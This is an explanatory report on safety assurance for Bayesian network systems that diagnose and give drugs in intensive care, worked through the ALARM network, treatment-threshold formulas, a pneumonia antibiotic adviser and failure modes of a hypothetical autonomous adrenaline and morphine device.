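# Safety assurance for Bayesian network systems that recommend or give treatment

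## What is a Bayesian network, and what does safety assurance mean?

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows join variables and each variable has a probability table. In medicine the variables are usually diseases, internal states of the body and measurements, and most arrows run from a cause to its effect. The graph and the tables together define a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability for every possible combination of values. A clinician or a monitor enters the values observed in a patient, called the "evidence", and a program calculates how probable each disease is given this evidence.

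The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the method its name and modern form in the late 1980s. Earlier medical expert systems used if-then rules with improvised scores for uncertainty. *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support* (van Gerven, 2007) reports that, as a result, the diagnosis could depend on the order in which a user typed in the findings. Developers had avoided probability theory because a full joint distribution needs a huge number of probabilities, and the data to estimate them were scarce. The arrows of a Bayesian network reduce the number of probabilities needed.

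Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. A doctor advised by a network can weigh a wrong probability against other opinions, but if the system uses that probability to start an infusion pump, the error can injure the patient before anyone has looked at it.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Two conditions can leave the heart pumping too little blood with each beat. In hypovolemia there is too little fluid in the circulation. In left ventricular failure the heart's main pumping chamber is too weak. Let a third variable, stroke volume, stand for the amount pumped per beat, and draw an arrow to it from each condition. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, prints a larger network that contains these three variables, and its numbers will do here. Before any measurement, hypovolemia has a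 probability of 0.20 and left ventricular failure 0.05. Stroke volume has a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of its parents' states:

| Hypovolemia | Left ventricular failure | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| no | no | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Writing H, L and S for the three variables, the joint distribution is the product of the tables:

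P(H, L, S) = P(H) × P(L) × P(S | H, L)

In a network of any size, the joint probability is likewise the product of one table entry per variable, each taken from the row that matches the states of that variable's parents.

Now suppose that a monitor reports a low stroke volume. There are four ways this could have come about, and the formula gives the probability of each:

- both conditions: 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.0098
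- hypovolemia alone: 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.0950
- left ventricular failure alone: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0380
- neither: 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0380

They add up to 0.1808. Hypovolemia is present in the first two, so its probability given the low reading is (0.0098 + 0.0950) / 0.1808, or about 58%. This is the posterior probability, and calculating it is called inference. The single measurement has raised the probability of hypovolemia from 20% to 58% and the probability of left ventricular failure from 5% to 26%.

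If a scan then confirms left ventricular failure, only the first and third cases remain, and the probability of hypovolemia drops to 0.0098 / 0.0478, or about 21%. The failing heart already explains the low reading, so little reason remains to suspect a second cause. The two diseases are connected through their shared effect, with no arrow between them.

Inference can also run forwards along the arrows. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three variables. Learning that a patient smokes raises the probability of lung cancer from 6.4% to 10%, which in turn raises the probability of a positive X-ray from 15.4% to 18.5%.

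### The ALARM network

The larger network is ALARM ("A Logical Alarm Reduction Mechanism"), which Beinlich and colleagues published in 1989. They built it to explore probabilistic reasoning in a system of alarm messages for patient monitoring. According to Douthwaite, its purpose was to reduce false alarms in intensive care. It has since become a standard test case for new algorithms, mainly because it is public, medically meaningful and of manageable size.

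ALARM has 37 variables and 46 arrows. Eight variables are diagnoses, 13 are intermediate and 16 are findings such as blood pressure or the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath. The printout in Douthwaite's appendix does not label these groups, but the diagnoses are easy to pick out. Twelve variables have no arrow pointing into them, and four of those are machine settings or instrument errors. The other eight are hypovolemia, left ventricular failure, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), pulmonary embolus (a clot in the arteries of the lung), insufficient anaesthesia, a misplaced breathing tube, a kinked tube and a disconnected one. The last three are faults in the breathing equipment, which are easy to mistake for illness when monitoring a patient.

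The intermediate variables stand for things that no instrument reads directly. For example, ALARM has one variable for the patient's true heart rate and separate variables for three readings of it, taken from the blood pressure monitor, the electrocardiogram and the oxygen sensor. Another variable represents interference from electrocautery, the use of electric current to seal blood vessels, which can distort the electrocardiogram and oxygen sensor readings at the same time. Inference can therefore give less weight to a suspect reading that would set off a simple alarm.

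Multiplying together the number of states of each variable gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ possible combinations of values. (Douthwaite gives a figure above 10⁵⁰⁰, which cannot be right for the network he prints.) The tables define the probability of every combination with 509 independent numbers.

Douthwaite also uses ALARM as the diagnostic core of the Autonomous Monitoring and Treatment System (AMTS), a hypothetical device that would give adrenaline and morphine without supervision.

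### Where the arrows and the numbers come from

Developers can take a network's structure and probabilities from experts, data or both. For ALARM, medical experts supplied the structure, and the network combines their diagnostic knowledge with patient statistics and the results of medical studies. *Probabilistic diagnosis using a reformulation of the INTERNIST 1 QMR knowledge base* describes a network for internal medicine whose probabilities came from the disease profiles of an existing diagnostic program and from national hospital-discharge statistics.

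Experts are usually better at drawing a network's arrows than at estimating its probabilities. According to Douthwaite, the probabilities they give often contradict one another or are seriously too high or too low. Estimating the probabilities from data avoids some of these problems. In the simplest method, the developer counts cases, so if 33 of 100 patient records show a condition, the table gets 0.33. But the records have to cover every row of the table, and each row is a different combination of the parents' values. In ALARM, the variable for catecholamines, the group of stress hormones that includes adrenaline, has four parents and so 54 rows. Some of those combinations will hardly ever appear in a modest hospital database.

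Learning the arrows from data is harder still. In a network with two variables, flu and fever, an arrow from flu to fever can reproduce the same frequencies as an arrow from fever to flu, so collecting more records cannot show which is right. An algorithm may return either, and a reader who assumes the arrow points from cause to effect may be wrong. This matters for treatment because someone who concludes that fever causes flu might try to cure the flu by lowering the fever, which does not work.

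### Exact and approximate inference

Adding up four cases by hand is exact inference. For ALARM the same sum could have an enormous number of terms, so practical programs use the structure of the graph. The most common method converts the network into a "junction tree". The program first links any parents that share a child, then adds further links until no long loops remain. It then groups the variables into overlapping clusters and passes partial sums between neighbouring clusters until they all agree. The program can then read each posterior from a small local table, and the result equals that of the full sum. Beinlich and colleagues ran two exact algorithms on ALARM, and Douthwaite assumes exact inference for the AMTS.

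This approach can fail for large or densely connected networks, because the clusters grow too big to store. Developers then accept an approximation, often by sampling. The program generates many random cases consistent with the observed values and counts how many have the disease. The internal medicine network used this kind of simulation. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimate of a true posterior of 58% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Common sampling methods produce cases that resemble one another, which generally makes the error larger. The estimate eventually converges on the right answer, but Douthwaite points out that it can be difficult to tell when it has. Two runs on the same patient can also give slightly different numbers, which is harmless for most purposes but less so when the posterior is close to the probability at which treatment begins. Variational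 methods, another kind of approximation, give the same answer every time, though it may be off by a fixed amount.

### Four terms from safety engineering

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to patient harm. For a pump that delivers adrenaline, one hazard is an infusion that runs when the patient does not need it. This state is a hazard even if the patient is not harmed, and engineers try to prevent it or stop it quickly.

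Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification requires the pump to stop within two seconds of a stop command, an engineer can send the command a few hundred times and measure the delay.

Validation means checking whether the system does what patients and clinicians need in the setting where they use it. Suppose the pump's specification requires a warning five minutes before the syringe is empty, and the pump always gives that warning on time. If nurses on the ward need fifteen minutes to prepare a new syringe, the pump fails validation even though it passed verification.

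A safety case is a structured argument, backed by safety evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety evidence is material that supports a safety claim, whereas evidence in a Bayesian network is the observed values that a user enters. For a morphine pump, the claim might be that no single fault can make the pump deliver a dangerous dose to an adult in intensive care, and the safety evidence might include a fault analysis, test records and a hardware limit on the flow rate. This safety case would not justify using the pump on a children's ward, where a much smaller dose would be dangerous.

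### Why testing the code is not enough

Code determines most of the behaviour of ordinary medical software, so testing the code provides much of the safety assurance. Van Gerven explains, however, that a Bayesian network system keeps its medical knowledge separate from the inference engine, the general-purpose program that does the calculating. The same engine can run any number of networks, and even an engine without faults can produce wrong results if a network's probability tables are wrong.

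In the worked example, 20% of the hospital unit's patients had hypovolemia. If the table is changed to describe a unit where only 2% do, and everything else stays the same, the same low stroke volume gives a 10% probability of hypovolemia and a 46% probability of left ventricular failure. The leading diagnosis has switched without any change to the code. The two conditions need different treatment, since fluid is the usual remedy for hypovolemia but can make a failing heart worse. Neither result is a software bug, because each is correct for the unit its table describes, but either could mislead doctors in the other unit.

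Such mistakes do get into real files. In the copy of ALARM that Douthwaite prints, the table for the blood pressure monitor gives a 98% chance of a "low" heart-rate reading when the instrument is working and the patient's true rate is normal, but only a 40% chance when the true rate is low. The rows appear to be in the wrong order, although the rows used in the worked example make physiological sense. An inference program that loaded this file would treat a low reading as evidence for a normal heart rate over a low one, by about 2.5 to 1, and every test of the program itself would still pass.

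More thorough code testing would not find the error either. For the most critical aircraft software, the aviation standard DO-178C requires tests to exercise the individual conditions behind each decision in the code. Douthwaite argues that such techniques are much less useful for Bayesian networks, because a network's behaviour depends so heavily on its model and data. Entering a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.01 adds no branch to the program, so a test suite can cover all of the code without revealing the error. The tables and arrows therefore need their own checks, although some wrong numbers do far more damage than others.

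### How far such networks have come into use

Douthwaite reported in September 2018 that there was no published literature on deploying Bayesian network systems in directly safety-critical roles. Almost all the networks in use supported human decisions or did narrow jobs with well-defined behaviour.

Hospitals had made little use of Bayesian networks even as advisers. Kyrimi and colleagues describe clinical adoption of the published networks as negligible, despite a large and fast-growing literature. Their search returned 3,810 papers, of which they reviewed 123, all published between 2012 and 2018, and they concluded that a gap remained between having an accurate network and having one that affects clinical practice. Both works are too old to show whether a manufacturer or hospital has since let a Bayesian network control a treatment directly, so the 2018 finding may not hold in 2026. It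 does show that a developer at that time had no published service record to draw on and would have had to build the case for safety from analysis and new tests.

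## How does a diagnosis become a dose?

A posterior probability affects a patient only when a rule turns it into an action. In a system that gives drugs, this rule is one of several steps from a sensor to a pump, and most of those steps happen outside the Bayesian network.

### One blood pressure reading, from sensor to pump

A patient in intensive care may have a catheter in an artery, with a sensor that turns blood pressure into an electrical signal. The monitor turns the signal into a number, such as a mean pressure of 58 millimetres of mercury. Software then cleans the data by discarding readings taken while a nurse was flushing the line, averaging over several heartbeats and checking the unit. The same pressure is 7.7 in kilopascals, so a program that mixes up the two units will misjudge it badly.

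ALARM's blood pressure variable has only three states, low, normal and high, so the software has to convert a reading of 58 into one of them. If the boundary between low and normal is 65, then 58 and 35 both become "low", although 35 is far more dangerous, and 66 becomes "normal". Douthwaite discusses the same loss of information for heart rate. Adding a category such as "very high" might reveal a disorder that three categories miss, but it might also make the network too sensitive to quirks in its training data. The copy of ALARM in his appendix lists the states without their boundaries, so whoever installs the network has to choose them.

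The program enters "low" and the other readings as evidence, then runs inference to compute the posterior probabilities. A decision rule compares the posterior for anaphylaxis with a threshold to determine whether to command adrenaline.

The dose needs a separate calculation, because ALARM has no variable for body weight, drug or dose. For a patient of 70 kg, an infusion of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute comes to 7 micrograms a minute. If the syringe holds 60 micrograms per millilitre, the pump has to run at 7 millilitres an hour. A correct diagnosis can still end in a tenfold overdose if someone loads a syringe with a solution ten times as concentrated as the software assumes.

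The adrenaline narrows the patient's blood vessels and raises their blood pressure, so the sensor's next reading includes the effect of the dose the system has already given. A device that repeats this cycle without waiting for a person is a closed-loop system.

### The treatment threshold

Doctors often treat before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor wants to be nearly certain of cancer before starting it.

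The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer put this reasoning into a formula, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate. It starts from four possible outcomes and gives each a utility, a number that expresses how good the outcome is:

- U₁: the patient has the disease and receives the treatment
- U₂: the patient does not have the disease but receives the treatment
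- U₃: the patient has the disease and goes untreated
- U₄: the patient does not have the disease and goes untreated

If the probability of disease is p, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

treat: p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

do not treat: p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

Treating is better when the first line is larger than the second, which means that

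p × (U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p) × (U₄ − U₂)

The difference U₁ − U₃ is B, the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease. The difference U₄ − U₂ is H, the net harm of treating a patient who does not. The condition becomes p × B > (1 − p) × H, and solving it for p gives the treatment threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, it is 10%.

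B and H can come from clinical trials. Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients, and a drug halves this risk but kills 1% of people who take it. For a patient with the disease, the drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 11%, so B is 9 percentage points. For a patient without the disease, the drug adds a 1% risk of death, so H is 1 point. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh the two kinds of harm differently. Someone who considers a death caused by the drug twice as bad as a death from the disease has a threshold of 20%, so two patients with the same posterior may rightly receive different treatment.

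The formula has limits that matter for an automatic system. It assumes that no further diagnostic information is available, but a bedside monitor constantly produces new readings, so waiting another minute may be the best choice. B and H are also averages over groups of trial patients, and nobody can know their true values for an individual patient.

The formula also does not fit a diagnosis defined by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. For these cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues assume that the patient has the underlying condition and set a threshold for the risk of the event instead. With the drug above, which halves the risk and harms 1%, treatment would be worthwhile once the risk of the event exceeded 2%. A developer who applied the 10% threshold from the first calculation to a network that predicts events would leave many patients without a drug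 they should have had.

Even where the formula fits, doctors have rarely used it, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they act on. A machine using the formula might therefore treat patients whom most doctors would not.

### Adrenaline for a 3% chance of anaphylaxis

In anaphylaxis the blood vessels widen, so their resistance to the flow of blood drops. ALARM represents this with an arrow from anaphylaxis to vascular resistance. In Douthwaite's copy of the tables, anaphylaxis has a prior probability of 1%. Resistance is low in 98% of patients with anaphylaxis and in 30% of patients without it. Now suppose that the patient's resistance is known to be low:

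- anaphylaxis and low resistance: 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098
- no anaphylaxis and low resistance: 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.2970

The posterior probability of anaphylaxis is 0.0098 / 0.3068, or about 3.2%. The finding roughly triples the probability, but about 97 in 100 patients with the finding still do not have anaphylaxis.

Whether to give adrenaline depends on B and H, which are not in the network. Untreated anaphylaxis can kill within minutes, so B is large, but adrenaline can trigger a heart attack in someone who did not need it. If the designers judge the benefit to be 50 times the harm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the system gives the drug. If they judge it to be 10 times the harm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the system withholds it. The break-even ratio is about 30 to 1, so two hospitals with identical networks could treat identical patients differently if one set the ratio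 above 30 and the other set it below.

No combination of readings can raise ALARM's probability of anaphylaxis above 3.2%. The only arrow linking anaphylaxis to the rest of the network goes to vascular resistance, so blood pressure, heart rate and every other measurement can affect its probability only through what they imply about resistance. If resistance is certainly low, the probability of anaphylaxis is 3.2%. If resistance is certainly normal or certainly high, it is about 0.03%. When resistance is uncertain, the probability is a weighted average of these figures.

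A posterior that is good enough to explain an alarm can be useless for deciding whether to give an injection. With these tables, the system never gives adrenaline if the threshold is above 3.2%. If the threshold is just below that, every patient with a definitely low resistance gets the drug, which by the same tables is 31% of all patients. A doctor would look for a rash or swelling, or ask whether the patient had just received a new antibiotic, but ALARM has no variables for any of these.

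### Choosing among several drugs

A single threshold is enough when the choice is between one treatment and none. With several treatments, a developer can extend the network into an influence diagram, which adds two kinds of node. A decision node lists the available treatments, and a value node holds a utility for each combination of treatment and outcome. The program calculates the expected utility of every treatment and picks the highest:

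expected utility of treatment d = sum over outcomes b of u(d, b) × P(b | evidence, d)

Here u(d, b) is the utility of outcome b under treatment d. The following utilities are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a patient who may have a lung infection:

| Treatment | Common bacterium | Resistant bacterium | No infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Narrow antibiotic | 90 | 20 | 95 |
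| Broad antibiotic | 80 | 80 | 85 |

The broad antibiotic works against both bacteria, but it scores 10 points less than the narrow one unless the patient has the resistant bacterium. If the posteriors are 70% for the common bacterium, 10% for the resistant one and 20% for no infection, the expected utilities are 36 for no treatment, 84 for the narrow drug and 81 for the broad drug. If the probability of the resistant bacterium rises to 20% and that of the common one falls to 60%, the narrow drug's expected utility drops to 77. The broad drug's stays at 81, so it becomes the better choice.

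A treatment threshold still applies. Choosing the broad drug loses 10 points if the resistant bacterium is absent and gains 60 if it is present, so the broad drug is the better choice once the probability of the resistant bacterium exceeds 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14%. An influence diagram compares all the treatments in this way at once.

### The pneumonia system

*A probabilistic and decision-theoretic approach to the management of infectious disease* (Lucas, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2000) describes an influence diagram built for intensive care in Utrecht. It advises on antibiotics for patients who may have caught pneumonia while on a ventilator. Laboratory cultures take at least 48 hours to identify the bacteria, and doctors usually have to start treatment before then. Broad-spectrum antibiotics are the safest guess for the current patient, but using them encourages resistant bacteria,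 so part of the harm falls on later patients.

The network covers seven kinds of bacteria. The time a patient has spent in hospital and on the ventilator affects which of them are likely to have settled in the airways (colonisation). Colonisation can lead to pneumonia, which produces signs such as fever and discoloured sputum. Two rules keep the probability tables small. Pneumonia is present if at least one of the seven bacteria is causing it, and a treatment "covers" the patient only if it works against all seven. Experts had to estimate every probability because doctors seldom recorded this kind of pneumonia in the hospital's files.

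The system could prescribe none, one or two of 23 drugs, which gave 277 possible treatments. That was too many for the program to compare in practice, so the developers kept the 33 they considered adequate for most patients. To rank them, they rescaled the utilities as probabilities of one extra variable, which allowed an ordinary inference program to find the best treatment. A mistyped utility can therefore do the same sort of damage as a mistyped probability.

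The first version scored treatments on coverage alone. One patient, on a ventilator for two days, had discoloured sputum and crackling sounds in the lungs but no fever and no signs on the X-ray. The network gave a 99% probability that this patient did not have pneumonia. For another patient, it gave a probability of pneumonia of almost 100%. The system recommended the same powerful combination, piperacillin with amikacin, for both.

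The result follows from the threshold formula. If a utility function rewards coverage and includes no penalty for treatment, H is zero, so the threshold H / (H + B) is also zero. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* requires H to be above zero because every real treatment does some harm. The first patient's diagnosis was sensible, but the utility values applied to it were wrong.

Lucas and colleagues then penalised broader antibiotics, first grouping them into five classes from very narrow to very broad, then into eight. The recommendations were still often too broad. They suspected this was because the system required a treatment to work against all seven bacteria. Under that rule, a treatment with a 95% chance of working against each one has only about a 70% chance of covering the patient (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), so even unlikely bacteria can lead the system to choose stronger drugs.

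To fix this, they ignored any bacterium with a posterior below 30%, a figure their infectious-disease expert chose after looking at the results for several patients. This generally narrowed the choice of drugs, but it could also exclude a bacterium that was present. For the patient with definite pneumonia, the cut-off would have excluded *Staphylococcus aureus*, which the network had put at 19% and the laboratory later found. The cut-off also differs from a treatment threshold because it does not depend on B or H.

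*A Model-based Approach to Improved Prescription of Antibiotics*, a later description by Lucas, Schurink and colleagues, adds side effects to coverage and breadth in the utility function. No measurement can show how the three should be weighed against each other. The developers of the 2000 version said the same about their own utilities, which they could judge only by trying them out.

### The design of the AMTS

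Unlike the Utrecht system, which advised doctors, Douthwaite's AMTS would give drugs itself. Nobody has built it. He combined published designs on paper, including a diagnostic system for satellites and one for monitoring disorders of pregnancy. He cites automatic insulin delivery as a precedent for software that controls a drug, but the AMTS would replace conventional control logic with a Bayesian network, so that one device could in principle treat a wider range of conditions.

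The AMTS has three functions. It calls staff to the bedside, gives drugs, and displays an enriched picture of the patient's condition. Four networks support them:

- Two alert networks provide duplicate signals on whether to call a doctor or nurse.
- The diagnosis network, which is ALARM, determines whether the patient receives a drug.
- The data fusion network combines readings from the medical devices for display to staff.

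Only two of ALARM's eight diagnoses lead to a drug: adrenaline for anaphylaxis and morphine for insufficient anaesthesia. Douthwaite assumes that the probabilities came from complete patient records and that the networks stop learning once installed. All the variables are discrete, inference is exact, and no clinician supervises the treatment.

Oddly, the system duplicates the job of calling for help across two networks but leaves control of the drugs to one. Three of the four networks also depend on the same data collection process, so a change in how ward staff take measurements could distort all three at once while the software appeared to run normally.

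None of the networks represents time, which can cause problems in a closed loop. Suppose a system gives adrenaline when the probability of anaphylaxis is above 2%, and it starts an infusion because low vascular resistance has raised the probability to 3.2%. The drug returns resistance to normal. ALARM has no variable for the adrenaline, so it treats the new reading as if the patient were untreated, and the probability falls to about 0.03%. A rule that used only the latest posterior would then stop the infusion. Resistance could drop again, and the cycle would repeat.

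Networks that link a patient's state at one moment to their state at the next can avoid this if they include the treatment. Lucas and colleagues sketched one for pneumonia, but it needed too much data and computation. They instead used variables that record how long the patient has been in hospital and on the ventilator. That may be enough for choosing an antibiotic once every few days, but an adrenaline infusion can need adjusting within minutes.

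### Four degrees of authority

The same recommendation carries a different risk depending on what has to happen before the drug reaches the patient. A system can advise, act after a person confirms, act unless a person vetoes, or act alone.

These four degrees condense longer scales. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applies ten levels devised by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, from full human control at level 1 to a machine that acts without informing anyone at level 10. The American Medical Association, or AMA, distinguishes three levels of autonomous AI in the code set that American doctors use to report their services. They run from systems whose suggestions a clinician must put into effect to systems that start treatment unless a clinician takes the initiative to contest it. A 2026 revision sharpened the definitions and kept the basic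 structure, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The scales line up roughly as follows:

| Degree of authority | If nobody responds | Sheridan's levels | AMA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | No drug | 2–4 | I |
| Act after confirmation | No drug | 5 | I |
| Act unless vetoed | Drug given | 6 | II |
| Act alone | Drug given | 7–10 | III |

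The biggest step is between confirmation and veto. If a nurse is busy with another patient, a system that needs confirmation delays the treatment, while one with a veto goes ahead. Which is safer depends on the drug. A missed dose of adrenaline in anaphylaxis may be fatal. A delay in giving morphine usually means more pain, but an unneeded dose can stop a patient's breathing. A designer could reasonably let the same device give adrenaline unless a nurse vetoes it, but require confirmation for morphine.

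A single label may still not show which tasks the system does and which it leaves to the doctor. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a 2017 technical report for medical electrical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, which recommends considering separately who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. The Utrecht software generates and selects options but leaves execution and monitoring to the doctor, while the AMTS does all four. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, argues for also stating who sets the goals, who can override the system and who remains accountable.

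The Utrecht developers took some care to keep their system advisory. In the version Lucas and colleagues prepared for a clinical trial, doctors entered their own diagnosis and preferred antibiotic before the software showed them anything. The software gave advice in about half the cases, and the doctors then entered a final choice, with reasons for any change.

A system can also gain authority while it is in use. In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic, which is not a Bayesian network, renews routine prescriptions. In January 2026, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software would handle that class alone. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every order in this initial phase and that the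 company expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot covers 190 common medicines but excludes injectable drugs and pain medication, and therefore both drugs that the AMTS would give.

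## How can such a system harm a patient?

A system that controls a drug can injure a patient by giving the drug when it is not needed or withholding it when it is. Engineers often look for such failures with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each function can fail, what would follow, how severe the harm would be and what could cause it. Douthwaite did an FMEA for the hypothetical AMTS, using five severity classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and negligible.

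| Function | Failure | Possible harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give adrenaline | Withheld when needed | Death or serious injury from anaphylaxis | Catastrophic |
| Give adrenaline | Given when not needed | Heart attack, organ failure or death | Hazardous |
| Give morphine | Withheld when needed | Severe discomfort | Minor |
| Give morphine | Given when not needed | Overdose, with serious injury or death | Hazardous |
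| Alert staff | No alert when needed | Serious injury or discomfort | Hazardous |
| Display the patient's condition | Wrong condition shown | Very small risk that staff give the wrong treatment | Negligible |

Wrongly withholding morphine is much safer than wrongly giving it, but either mistake with adrenaline can kill, so a designer cannot make the device safe simply by having it stop when in doubt. The "minor" rating for withheld morphine is debatable because a diagnosis of insufficient anaesthesia triggers the drug, and a patient who has received a muscle relaxant may be awake and in pain but unable to move or call for help.

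Risk depends on how often a failure happens as well as how severe it is, and the most severe failure may also be the rarest. Suppose the system knows each patient's vascular resistance and gives adrenaline whenever the probability of anaphylaxis is above 2%. According to ALARM's tables, out of 10,000 patients it would withhold adrenaline from 2 who need it (the "catastrophic" failure) and give it to 2,970 who do not (the "hazardous" one).

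Douthwaite prints only part of the analysis, and that part has no rows for the right drug given late or at the wrong dose, or for an unnecessary alert. In *Current perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in critical patient safety*, Barea Mendoza, Valiente Fernandez and colleagues (2025) warn that staff who get too many trivial alerts may start to disregard all of them. They cite rule-based prescription software with an alert rate of 37.1%, where only 5.3% of alerts led to a changed prescription. One unnecessary alert from the AMTS would do little harm by itself, but a few hundred could make staff slow to respond to a necessary one.

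### From a wrong diagnosis back to its cause

When the AMTS withholds adrenaline, the FMEA lists an error in the state of the anaphylaxis variable and an error in the inference algorithm as the two possible causes that involve the network. Douthwaite admits that this explains little about how the error arises. In an ordinary pump, "valve stuck open" identifies a part that an engineer can inspect, but a posterior probability has no such part because the program calculates it from the patient's readings and potentially from every table in the network.

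In the small network from the first section, a low stroke volume gave a 58% probability of hypovolemia. If someone enters the prior probability of left ventricular failure as 0.50 instead of 0.05, the probability of hypovolemia drops to 27%, because heart failure now seems a much likelier explanation for the low reading. An FMEA would record an error in the hypovolemia variable, even though that variable's own table is correct.

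Engineers can apply the same kind of analysis to smaller parts. Douthwaite describes NASA guidance that recommended an analysis similar to an FMEA for each node and connection in a flight-control system's neural network. For a system that gives drugs, the analysis also has to cover everything between the sensor and the pump.

### Readings that are wrong, missing or too coarse

An arterial pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If a nurse lowers the bed by 10 centimetres and the sensor stays where it is on its pole, every reading is about 7 millimetres of mercury too low. A true mean pressure of 70 is read as 63. If the program classes pressures below 65 as low, it enters "low" for a patient whose pressure is normal.

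A disconnected pressure line is easier to notice, since the reading may fall almost to zero. But once the software converts that reading to a category, it also becomes "low", the same as a real pressure of 58. ALARM has variables for faults in its heart-rate readings but none for a fault in the blood pressure reading, so inference can explain the false value only as a change in the patient. Any check for impossible readings must therefore come before the conversion.

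Missing readings can do as much damage as false ones. Suppose the stroke volume monitor fails and the software fills the gap with "normal". In the small network, the probability of hypovolemia falls from 20% to 12%, and that of left ventricular failure falls from 5% to 0.2%, which almost rules it out. The software should instead enter nothing, which leaves both probabilities unchanged. Even this can mislead if the gap is related to the patient's condition. Oxygen sensors on the finger tend to lose their signal when circulation is poor, so the sickest patients may have the most gaps.

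Sorting correct readings into categories can also hide a trend. If a normal heart rate runs from 60 to 100, a bleeding patient whose heart rate climbs from 62 to 98 in ten minutes stays in the "normal" category the whole time. A later rise from 99 to 101 changes the category and may move the posterior sharply, although the patient has barely changed. Douthwaite wants developers to justify the categories they choose.

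### Diseases and arrows that are not there

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is common in intensive care and often widens the blood vessels. ALARM has no variable for sepsis, so inference cannot include it among the possible explanations. A septic patient with low vascular resistance gets a 3.2% probability of anaphylaxis, the same as any other patient with that finding, and a system with a 2% threshold gives adrenaline. The drug may raise the patient's blood pressure for a while, which makes the treatment look successful, but it does not treat the infection.

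A missing arrow is harder to spot because all the variables seem to be present. Anaphylaxis can narrow the airways, and a ventilator then needs more pressure to push air into the lungs. ALARM has a variable for airway pressure, but no arrow connects it to anaphylaxis. The only causes of high pressure in ALARM are in the breathing equipment, so ALARM treats high pressure as a sign of a kinked or misplaced tube. A device using ALARM could therefore report a tubing problem when a ventilated patient's airway pressure is rising steeply because of anaphylaxis.

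Douthwaite compares this kind of error with the loss of *Schiaparelli*, a European spacecraft that crashed while landing on Mars. He says the software ran as intended, but the spacecraft's model of the atmospheric dynamics during landing was too simple.

Missing arrows can also make a network overconfident. Suppose 5% of patients on a ward have internal bleeding, and that blood pressure is low in 80% of them but in only 10% of the others. One low reading raises the probability of bleeding to 30%:

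(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The monitor also copies the reading to the patient's electronic chart, and the network has one variable for the monitor and another for the chart. If both depend on bleeding and no arrow connects them, the program treats them as independent findings and counts the same reading twice:

(0.05 × 0.80²) / (0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.10²) ≈ 0.77

The estimated probability of the diagnosis has risen from 30% to 77%, although the patient has not changed. Two separate sensors can cause a smaller rise of this kind if the same disturbance affects both.

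### A drug's effect mistaken for a symptom

ALARM does not represent time or treatment. As the previous section showed, this could make an adrenaline infusion start and stop repeatedly. It could also make one drug trigger another. In ALARM, insufficient anaesthesia affects the level of stress hormones, which affects the heart rate. Adrenaline is a stress hormone, and infusing it speeds up the heart, so the system could wrongly infer that anaesthesia is insufficient and give more anaesthetic.

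The AMTS can harm a patient even when every component works as designed. Suppose it correctly gives adrenaline to a patient with anaphylaxis. The patient's heart rate rises, and the program enters it in the network as "high". Since the network has no variable for the adrenaline, the fast heart rate can count as evidence that the patient is too lightly anaesthetised. If the probability of light anaesthesia crosses its own threshold, the AMTS gives morphine, which can lower blood pressure and slow breathing in someone who is already in shock.

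Drugs given by staff create the same problem. A nurse may already have started noradrenaline, a related drug that also narrows the blood vessels, and ALARM has no variable for that either. Barea Mendoza and colleagues list two noradrenaline infusions of different formulations running at once as a prescription error that software can detect. The AMTS could create a similar duplication without a doctor writing a second prescription.

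Douthwaite accepts that a network that does not model time may be sound for diagnosis. Problems arise when the device that makes the diagnosis also changes the patient's condition.

### Sampling that stops too soon

Douthwaite calls exact inference in the AMTS a relatively strong assumption, because many practical systems use approximations. A system that approximates by sampling can choose the wrong action even when its network and readings are correct.

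Suppose a system gives adrenaline when it estimates the probability of anaphylaxis to be above 2%, and a patient's true probability is 3.2%. If the system estimates the probability from 200 independent samples, about 23% of runs will produce an estimate of 2% or less, and the patient will not get the drug. With 1,000 samples, this happens in about 1.5% of runs.

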